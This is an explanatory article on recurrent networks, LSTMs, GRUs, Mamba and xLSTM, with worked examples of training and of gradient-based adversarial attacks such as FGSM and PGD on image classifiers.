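# Recurrent neural networks and LSTMs: how they work, how they are trained, and whether they are as brittle under adversarial inputs as convolutional networks

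## What a neural network computes and what an adversarial input is

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a program that learns from examples to process sequences such as text, speech or sensor readings. It reads a sequence one step at a time, applies the same learned numbers at every step, and carries forward a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that holds what it retains from earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best-known kind of RNN. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over its whole input, and engineers have used it mainly for images. In 2013 researchers found that a carefully chosen change to a photograph, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Ordinary CNNs still fail this way in 2026.

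### Layers, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers x (the brightness of each pixel, say) and returns a list of scores, one for each possible answer. Between the two lie layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes every result through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, write this as

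z⁽⁰⁾ = x,  z⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ z⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

where l counts the layers. Without the curve, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

| Activation | Formula | Output range | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a) | 0 upwards | 1, wherever a is positive |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) | between 0 and 1 | 0.25, at a = 0 |
| tanh | (eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ) | between −1 and 1 | 1, at a = 0 |

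Image networks mostly use ReLU, while LSTMs rely on the sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out at both ends. At a = 5 the sigmoid is 0.993 and its slope is below 0.007, so a small change in its input barely changes its output.

A classifier usually turns its final scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss measures how wrong the answer is. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over many examples. It uses the gradient, a list of derivatives that show how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, starting from the loss and applying the chain rule layer by layer back towards the input. Training then changes each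 weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues point out that the same backward pass also computes the derivatives with respect to the input. An attacker can use these to change the input while keeping the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to fixed data as training does.

### A convolution by hand

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 4, 3, 1 and a filter of width 3 with the weights −1, 0, 1. Lay the filter over the first three numbers, multiply pairwise and add. Then shift it one place and do the same again:

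- over 1, 2, 4: −1 + 0 + 4 = 3
- over 2, 4, 4: −2 + 0 + 4 = 2
- over 4, 4, 3: −4 + 0 + 3 = −1
- over 4, 3, 1: −4 + 0 + 1 = −3

The filter gives a positive number where the sequence rises and a negative one where it falls. ReLU turns the four results into 3, 2, 0, 0. A fully connected layer from six numbers to four would have 24 separate weights. In this convolutional layer, 12 of those weights are zero and the other 12 repeat the filter's three numbers, which is why Xu and colleagues call a CNN a sparse version of a fully connected network.

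The reduction in weights grows quickly with size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a small CNN to sort 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into ten classes. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each 3 by 3, over the picture. These filters have 288 weights in total, while a fully connected layer with the same output would need almost 20 million. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. A second convolutional layer with 64 filters and another round of pooling leave 3,136 numbers, which a final fully connected layer turns into ten scores.

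We can turn the six-number example into a complete toy classifier by adding up the four results after ReLU and answering "rising" whenever the total exceeds 4.7. Here the total is 5, so the answer is "rising". The backward pass computes the derivatives of this total with respect to the six inputs. ReLU passes a derivative through unchanged where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, so only the first two filter positions contribute. Each contributes −1, 0, 1 to the derivatives for the three numbers it covers. Added up, the derivatives for the six inputs are −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

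To lower the total, an attacker would therefore raise the first two numbers and lower the next two. Changing each by 0.1 gives 1.1, 2.1, 3.9, 3.9, 3, 1, which lowers the total to 4.6 and flips the answer. If the attacker instead moved each of those four numbers up or down by 0.1 at random, the answer would flip one time in sixteen.

### Small changes within a budget

That altered sequence is an adversarial input. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to the input x. An adversarial input is x + z, where z is a deliberately chosen change no larger than a budget ε, and f(x + z) differs from f(x). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers also require f(x) to be the correct label.

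For images, the size of a perturbation z is usually measured by its maximum norm, ‖z‖∞, which is the largest change to any single entry. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so it allows a large change to one entry if the others change little. A third measure is the number of altered entries. Xu and colleagues report an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough to fool a CNN on 63.5% of its test images.

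The budget must be small for an attack to be a meaningful test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, which no classifier could label. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but use them because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions. The maximum norm applies directly to sequences of sensor readings, but not to text, because a word cannot be changed by a numerical amount such as 0.1.

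Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most feed in inputs and see the outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer. An adversarial input transfers if it was made for one model but also works against another. A black-box attacker can therefore build a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting input to the real one. These terms are standard, and the US standards institute NIST uses them as headings in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). Carlini and colleagues advise testing with white-box attacks because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one,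 but not necessarily the reverse.

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran a targeted white-box attack. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weights until the label changed.

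They report that it worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a large convolutional network for photographs, correctly classified a set of randomly chosen photographs, then classified all of them as "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on the pixel scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberate changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large did less damage. It made the digits hard for people to read, but about half were still classified correctly.

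The researchers had expected the change that caused the misclassification to be a chance result of one training run. To check, they trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half of the MNIST training images, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other half. Then they made adversarial inputs for A and tested them on B and C.

| Test images | Errors by B (other layer sizes, same half) | Errors by C (same layer sizes, other half) |
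|---|---|---|
| Changed just enough to fool A (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

For the enlarged changes, the table supports the common claim that the same inputs fool separately trained networks. At the smallest size that fools A, network C makes only about two and a half times as many errors as under noise. All three networks were fully connected, and Szegedy and colleagues did not yet have transfer figures for convolutional ones, only a first impression from AlexNet that they might behave similarly.

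### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. For a small change z, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each entry of z times the matching entry of the gradient. Each entry of z may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The sum is therefore largest when every entry goes all the way to the limit, in the direction of its derivative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

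x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for all the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the input. The step uses only the signs of the derivatives. In the six-number example, the loss rises as the total falls, so the signs are +, +, −, −, and a step of 0.1 gives the same change made there by hand. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead and uses the loss for the label the attacker wants.

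A single FGSM step can make a network misclassify most images. Goodfellow and colleagues report that, at ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (They had rescaled the images, so this 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.) Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary CNN on MNIST, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

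FGSM treats the loss as if it rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. Where the loss bends, the step can miss. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget, which under the maximum norm means clipping each entry to within ε of its original value. Attackers normally start at a random point inside the budget and often try several. Durgule, for instance, takes 20 steps of size ε/4 from each of three random starts and counts the attack as successful if any of the three works.

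At the same budget, PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM. Both search the same set of permitted inputs, and FGSM is PGD stopped after one step of size ε from the original input. Continuing from there and keeping the best point found cannot make the attack weaker. With small steps and random starts, PGD is no longer guaranteed to match FGSM on every image, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the comparison to check the experiment: if the one-step attack does better, the iterative one has probably got stuck, and the model's gradients may be misleading. PGD was the stronger attack in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues. One network, which they had hardened by training it on attacked images, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20, all at a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

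It is less certain that PGD finds the worst input in the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, later found that the loss tended to level off too early in a version of PGD with momentum, whatever the step size, and that their own variant, which adapts the step size, reached higher losses. PGD has nonetheless remained the usual test, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes it as an effective and common baseline.

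### Accuracy under attack

A model is usually scored by its accuracy under attack, or robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attack. This figure is an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack might find errors that this one missed. Durgule's clothing classifier gets 91.6% of clean test pictures right, but none of the 10,000 under PGD at a budget of 0.1.

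Accuracy under attack depends on the attack's budget. A second copy of that network, which Durgule trained partly on pictures attacked at 0.1, kept 73.0% accuracy at that budget and 8.4% at 0.2. Accuracy also depends on which network is used to compute the attack. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under 7-step PGD computed on its own gradients. It scored 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without the hardening, only 1.3 points below its score on clean images. Adversarial inputs therefore transfer between convolutional networks, but how well they transfer depends heavily on how similar the networks are.

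None of these networks was recurrent. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the LSTM among the designs they thought were too close to linear to resist such attacks, but they did not test one. The results for convolutional networks may not carry over directly to recurrent ones. A change to one step of a sequence affects the output only through every later step, and it may shrink or grow along the way. The flat ends of the sigmoid and tanh can absorb a small change, but they can also shrink the gradients that an attack uses, which makes a fragile network look robust.

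## Running a sequence through a recurrent network and an LSTM

At step t, a plain recurrent network computes its new hidden state hₜ from the current input xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

The table W weights the input, the table U weights the previous hidden state, and b holds the offsets. The hidden state normally starts at all zeros. Every step reuses W, U and b, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. With 39 inputs per step and a hidden state of 100 numbers, W has 3,900 weights, U has 10,000 weights and b has 100 offsets. Another layer turns the hidden state into scores when the task requires an output.

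Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with W = 1, U = 0.5 and b = 0. The inputs 1, 0, 0 give the hidden states 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18, while the inputs 0, 0, 1 give 0, 0 and 0.76. The order of the inputs therefore matters, and the effect of an early input fades quickly. If U is raised to 2, every positive state drifts to 0.96 when there is no further input, so the state still shows that an earlier input was positive but not how large it was. Because tanh is curved, no choice of U keeps every value unchanged.

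### Three gates and a cell state

An LSTM carries a second list of numbers, the cell state cₜ, from step to step. It changes this list only by multiplication and addition, so a stored value does not have to pass through tanh at every step. The changes are controlled by gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1, with one value for each entry of the cell state. Multiplying a signal by these values sets how much of it passes.

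The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

Here σ is the sigmoid. The input gate iₜ, which sets how much new material enters the cell, and the output gate oₜ, which sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state, have the same form with their own weights:

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

The new material itself is the candidate gₜ. Its formula is that of the plain recurrent update:

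gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

The network then updates the cell state and computes the hidden state from it, where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

An LSTM computes four weighted sums where the plain network computes one, so an LSTM with 39 inputs and 100 cells has 56,000 weights, compared with 14,000 for the plain network.

This example follows one cell, starting at 0, for three steps. The gate and candidate values are given here, but a real network would compute them with the formulas above.

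| Step | f | i | g | Kept (f × old c) | Added (i × g) | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.684 | −0.05 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.54 | 0.603 |

The cell stores a value at step 1. At step 2 the input gate is almost shut and the forget gate almost fully open, so a candidate of −0.5 barely changes the cell state. At step 3 the cell discards nine tenths of the stored value and adds a new one, which brings the cell state to 0.603. If the output gate is then 0.8, the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(0.603), or about 0.43.

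In this example, raising g by 0.1 at step 3 raises the final cell state by 0.09. The same change at step 1 raises it by less than 0.009, because the change is multiplied by 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1. Both figures assume the gates stay fixed, but changing the input normally changes the gates too. If the forget gate at step 3 rose from 0.1 to 0.95, the final cell state would be 1.14 instead of 0.60. That would require a large change, since the sum inside the sigmoid would have to rise from −2.2 to 2.9.

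With a constant forget gate f and nothing new added, a stored value shrinks to fⁿ of its original size after n steps. A gate of 0.95 halves it in about 14 steps, and a gate of 0.99 in about 69. After 300 steps, a gate of 0.99 leaves about 5% of the value, while a gate of 0.95 leaves about 0.00002%. Builders can influence this decay through the offsets b_f. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), testing a redesigned LSTM in *xLSTM*, spread the starting offsets of sigmoid forget gates evenly between 3 and 6. With the rest of the sum at zero, those offsets give half-lives from 14 to 280 steps, so different cells start with memories of different lengths.

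### How the forget gate arrived, and which parts matter

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 without a forget gate. Their cell update was cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, so whatever entered the cell stayed there in full. They designed it this way to keep the training signal from vanishing as it passed back through many steps.

The drawback is that the cell can grow too large on long inputs. If the additions average 0.05 per step, the cell reaches 5 after 100 steps. The tanh of 5 is 0.9999, and the curve is almost flat there, so further changes in the cell barely affect the hidden state. With a forget gate of 0.95, the cell would instead settle at 1, where it loses 0.05 per step and gains the same amount.

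Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in 2000. This let an LSTM reset its own state and learn tasks with continuous input, according to Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*. Gers and Schmidhuber also introduced peepholes, extra weights that connect the cell state directly to the gates. Without peepholes, the gates cannot access a cell's contents while its output gate is shut, and Gers and Schmidhuber argued that precise timing requires that access. Many later versions omit peepholes, as do the equations above.

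Greff and colleagues tested which of these parts an LSTM needs. They took the standard design with peepholes and made eight variants, each with one change. The tasks were to label short slices of recorded speech with one of 61 speech sounds, to turn pen movements into text, and to predict the next chord in chorales by Bach. They trained 200 networks with randomly chosen settings for every combination of design and task, 5,400 in all, which took about 15 years of processor time. For each task, they compared the best tenth of each variant's networks with the best tenth of the standard design's.

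| Change to the standard LSTM | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate (f = 1) | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell state before output | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate (i = 1) | worse | worse | no clear difference |
| No output gate (o = 1) | worse | worse | no clear difference |
| No tanh on the candidate | worse | worse | no clear difference |
| One gate for input and forgetting (f = 1 − i) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
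| No peepholes | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gates also receive the previous gate values | no clear difference | no clear difference | worse |

Greff and colleagues found no LSTM variant significantly better than the standard design. The forget gate and the output tanh were the only parts needed on all three tasks. They suspect the output tanh is needed because, without it, a cell state that grows without limit would pass straight into the rest of the network.

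The networks were small, with 20 to 200 cells per layer, and Greff and colleagues did not test the parts in deep stacks or on large bodies of text. They also removed only one part at a time. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out that they never tried an LSTM with only a forget gate, so their results don't show whether an LSTM can do without both the input and output gates.

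### GRU or LSTM

The result for the single gate f = 1 − i helps explain the popularity of a simpler design. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has no separate cell state and two gates instead of three:

zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g (rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_g)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ gₜ

The update gate z replaces both the input gate and the forget gate. It sets what share of the new candidate is added, and the same share of the old state is removed. The reset gate r only controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In the three-step example, with z equal to the input gate at each step, the last formula gives 0.72, 0.598 and 0.600, close to the LSTM's cell values of 0.72, 0.634 and 0.603. The two designs differ little as long as the LSTM's forget gate closes when its input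 gate opens, and vice versa.

The GRU's advantage is that it has a quarter fewer weights than the LSTM, because it needs three weighted sums instead of four. Its state is also a weighted average of earlier candidates, so it always stays between −1 and 1. Greff and colleagues think this is why the GRU works without a tanh on its output. Unlike the GRU, the LSTM can open its input and forget gates together, which lets it add to a running total without erasing it. Its output gate also lets it store a value without passing it to the rest of the network until later.

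The evidence on accuracy does not settle the choice between the LSTM and the GRU. Greff and colleagues describe the results of an early comparison as mixed. Merging the GRU's two gates shrinks it further. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* cites an earlier study in which this version had two thirds of the full GRU's weights and performed about as well.

### Directions, layers and outputs

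A network that reads from left to right bases its output at step t only on inputs up to step t. A bidirectional network adds a second recurrent network that reads the same sequence from the end, and joins the two hidden states at each step. This roughly doubles the weights but lets every output depend on the whole sequence. Greff and colleagues used bidirectional LSTMs for speech and handwriting, where the complete recording was available before labelling began. For the chorales they used a single direction, because a network reading backwards would have already read the notes it was supposed to predict. A live system that must answer before the input ends can't read backwards from the end either, because the later inputs haven't arrived. An attacker who alters one input can affect every output of a bidirectional network, but only the outputs from that step onwards in a one-directional network.

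A network can also stack recurrent layers, so that the hidden state of one layer at step t becomes the input xₜ of the layer above. This adds computation at each step and lets the upper layers combine what the lower ones extract. But plain stacking can fail badly. Pöppel and colleagues trained LSTMs on 15 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is, on average, about the next one. A plain stack of LSTM layers reached a perplexity of 2,418, which means it had learned very little. When they added each layer's input to its output (a residual connection) and rescaled the numbers going into each layer, perplexity dropped to 35. The second network had fewer weights, 506 million against 608 million, so its size does not explain the gain.

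When the task is to assign one label to a whole sequence, such as the topic of a text, a final layer can take just the last hidden state as input. Early inputs then affect the label only to the extent that the forget gates have preserved their information. Averaging the hidden states from all steps instead gives early inputs a shorter path to the output but weights every step equally.

If each step needs its own label, the final layer runs at every step, as in the speech task of Greff and colleagues. In their handwriting task, the data did not show which pen movements belonged to which letter, so they used connectionist temporal classification. At every step, the network outputs one of 81 characters or a blank. A fixed rule then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "t, t, blank, o, o" becomes "to". The method suits tasks where the output follows the order of the input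 and is at most as long. Translation often breaks both conditions, so recurrent translation systems used two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a hidden state, and the decoder starts from that state and produces the translation one word at a time.

### A linear update: state space models and Mamba

LSTMs were among the leading networks for generating text until Transformers arrived in 2017. A Transformer relies on attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones and stores data on each. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM must finish step t before it can compute the gates of step t + 1. Pöppel and colleagues list this sequential processing as one of the LSTM's main limitations, together with the small amount a cell can store and its difficulty in revising a stored value.

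State space models remove the waiting by making the update linear in the previous state. In their basic form they compute

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ,  yₜ = C hₜ

with fixed tables A, B and C, and yₜ as the output. Written out, the output is C B xₜ + C A B xₜ₋₁ + C A² B xₜ₋₂ and so on. This is a convolution whose filter is as long as the sequence. If A = 0.5 and B = C = 1, the filter weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and onwards. The same layer can therefore run as a convolution during training, when the whole text is available, and step by step when it generates text.

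Its weakness is that it treats every input alike. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, illustrated this with a task in which the model must copy certain tokens that lie at random positions among filler. A network with fixed state space layers scored 18.3%. Their remedy was to compute B, C and a step size Δ afresh from each input, and with that change the same network scored 97.0%. Mamba, the design they built on this idea, updates its state as follows:

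Δₜ = softplus(w xₜ + b)

hₜ = e^(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Softplus is the function ln(1 + eᵃ), which is always positive. A is diagonal with negative entries, so each entry of the state shrinks at its own rate without mixing with the others. The factor e^(Δₜ A) acts as a forget gate. With A = −1, a step size of 0.05 keeps 95% of the old state and one of 2.3 keeps 10%, the same as the forget gates in steps 2 and 3 of the LSTM example. When the step size is softplus(a), this factor is exactly a sigmoid gate, because e^(−ln(1 + eᵃ)) equals 1 − σ(a). Gu and Dao prove that, in the simplest case, the update becomes hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ, where the gate gₜ = σ(w xₜ + b) depends only on the input.

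That proof uses the formula printed in their paper, but the released program works slightly differently, as *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. The program multiplies the input by Δₜ, as in the equations above, while the printed formula multiplies it by 1 − e^(−Δₜ) in the simplest case. For Δ = 0.05 the two factors are 0.050 and 0.049. For Δ = 2.3 they are 2.3 and 0.90, so the program gives the input more than twice the weight that the printed formula does, unless the learned Bₜ scales it down. Calculations of how far a changed input can move Mamba's state should therefore use the program's version.

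Unlike an LSTM's gates, Mamba's step size depends on the layer's current input and not on its previous state, which makes parallel training possible. If one step multiplies the state by a₁ and adds b₁, and the next multiplies by a₂ and adds b₂, the two together multiply by a₂a₁ and add a₂b₁ + b₂, so they can be treated as a single step. A processor can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, to find the combined effect of 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

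The linear update has a drawback that shows in the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In 2024, Pöppel and colleagues measured scores of 1.0 for an LSTM and 0.13 for Mamba, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lahoti and colleagues attribute Mamba's failure to the factor e^(Δₜ A), which is always positive. A network could solve the task by flipping the sign of a stored number each time it reads a 1, but multiplying by a positive factor cannot flip a sign. In their 2026 design, Mamba-3, the factor can rotate pairs of numbers, and half a turn flips their signs. Mamba-3 solved arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly with the rotation, but did no better than guessing without it.

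Its predecessor, Mamba-2, replaced the separate decay rates with one shared number that multiplies all entries of a state. This made training faster but the update less flexible.

### xLSTM

Pöppel and colleagues kept the LSTM's cell and changed its gates and its storage. One of their two new layers, the sLSTM, replaces the sigmoid in the input gate with an exponential, so that the gate can be far larger than 1. The forget gate may be exponential too. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) writes the update as

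cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ,  nₜ = fₜ nₜ₋₁ + iₜ,  hₜ = oₜ ⊙ cₜ / nₜ

where gₜ is again the candidate. The new number nₜ adds up the input gates, each reduced by the forget gates that came after it, so cₜ / nₜ is a weighted average of all candidates so far. Say a cell has stored 0.2 with an input gate of 1, and a better match with the value 0.9 comes along. If the input gate is now e⁵, about 148, and the forget gate stays at 1, the average moves to 0.895 in one step.

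An ordinary LSTM can also replace a stored value, as in step 3 of the worked example, but it has to close its forget gate at the same time. The argument for exponential gates therefore depends on experiments. Pöppel and colleagues had networks search a sequence for the item most similar to a reference and return the value attached to it. The LSTM had trouble switching to a better match when one appeared, while xLSTM was able to switch.

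The other new layer, the mLSTM, stores a table instead of one number per cell:

Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Here vₜ is a list of numbers to store, and kₜ is the key, another list used to retrieve it. Multiplying the table by a later list similar to kₜ returns approximately vₜ, provided that the other keys in the table are sufficiently different. The mLSTM's gates do not depend on the previous hidden state, so it can process a sequence in parallel, but it loses the same ability that Mamba does. A network of only mLSTM layers scored 0.04 on parity. A network of only sLSTM layers, which keep that dependence and must run step by step, scored 1.0.

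In 2024, Pöppel and colleagues, who designed xLSTM, then trained language models with about 1.4 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The perplexity was 8.89 for xLSTM, 9.14 for Mamba and 9.44 for a Llama-type Transformer. More recently, Lahoti and colleagues tested their own design, Mamba-3, and found that its average accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than a Transformer's at 1.5 billion weights. These results suggest that recurrent layers can perform as well as attention at moderate size, but they do not cover the largest models.

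### Language models that mix recurrent and attention layers

At larger sizes, developers have mostly combined recurrent layers with attention. Mamba's state has a fixed size, so each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text is, but the state cannot hold every detail of a long text. Attention stores data on every earlier token and can look up any of them, but it needs more time and memory per token as the text grows. A hybrid model uses mostly recurrent layers, plus some attention layers for exact recall.

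Mamba blocks make up seven eighths of the architecture in the Jamba family of models, according to *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026). The largest Jamba has 398 billion weights. All three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family combine Mamba with attention (NVIDIA, 2025). The smallest, Nemotron-3-Nano, uses Mamba-2 blocks and has about 30 billion weights, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that the model accepts up to a million tokens and generates text up to 3.3 times as fast as open models of similar size. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that a version with 120 billion weights generates text up to 2.2 times as fast as the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the recurrent layers, because the models also differ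 in other ways, and NVIDIA stored the larger model's weights at reduced precision to make it faster.

A pure Mamba model stores everything it retains of the text so far in its recurrent states, and Le Mercier and colleagues show that a short phrase can overwrite much of them. A hybrid also has attention layers, which may still recover what the recurrent layers have lost.

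## Training a recurrent network through time

Because all the steps share their weights, a change to U affects the last hidden state through every time step. Backpropagation through time accounts for this by unrolling the network, which means writing it out as a deep network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. It runs the sequence forward, stores all the hidden states, adds up the losses, and then applies ordinary backpropagation from the last step to the first. The gradient for each weight is the sum of the derivatives for its copies.

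The earlier network has a single hidden number, with W = 1 and U = 0.5, and its states for the inputs 1, 0, 0 are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. If the last state should have been 1 and the loss is ½(h₃ − 1)², the derivative of the loss with respect to h₃ is 0.18 − 1 = −0.82. Carrying the derivative back from hₜ to hₜ₋₁ means multiplying it by U and by the slope of tanh at step t, which is 1 − hₜ².

| Step | Slope of tanh | Derivative of loss for hₜ | Share of U's gradient | Share of W's gradient |
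|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.82 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Sum | | | −0.55 | −0.07 |

Training multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, U rises from 0.5 to 0.555. If the task also had losses at steps 1 and 2, the backward pass would add their derivatives to the signal at those steps.

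### The product of Jacobians

In the table the signal shrinks from 0.82 to 0.17 in two steps, because the backward pass multiplies it by 0.48 and then by 0.43. When the hidden state is a list, the multiplier becomes a Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how much each entry of hₜ changes with each entry of hₜ₋₁. For the plain network it is

Jₜ = diag(1 − hₜ²) U

where diag places the slopes on the diagonal of a table that is otherwise zero. By the chain rule, the link between an early state h_k and a late state h_T is the product of all the Jacobians between them:

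∂h_T / ∂h_k = J_T J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(k+1)

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of a loss at step T as a sum over all earlier steps k, in which each term contains this product. A term with a long product measures what the network should have done differently long ago. If every Jacobian scaled the signal by the same factor, this much would remain:

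| Factor per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 |

The gradient vanishes at 0.9 and explodes at 1.1. A vanishing gradient is easy to miss because the terms from recent steps are still large, so the total gradient looks normal and the network keeps learning, but only from recent inputs.

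Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) summarises his argument for sigmoid units. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so each factor along a path stays below 1 as long as the weight is below 4. Larger weights generally don't help, because they push the units' summed inputs towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it increases the long-range and short-range terms by the same factor.

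Pascanu and colleagues show more generally that the long-range terms in a tanh network must vanish if the largest singular value of U is below 1, which means that U shortens every list it multiplies. They state the condition for the largest eigenvalue, but their proof uses the norm of U, which is its largest singular value. For sigmoid units the threshold is 4. Above the threshold the gradient may explode, but it doesn't have to, because the activation function may be flat enough to shrink it.

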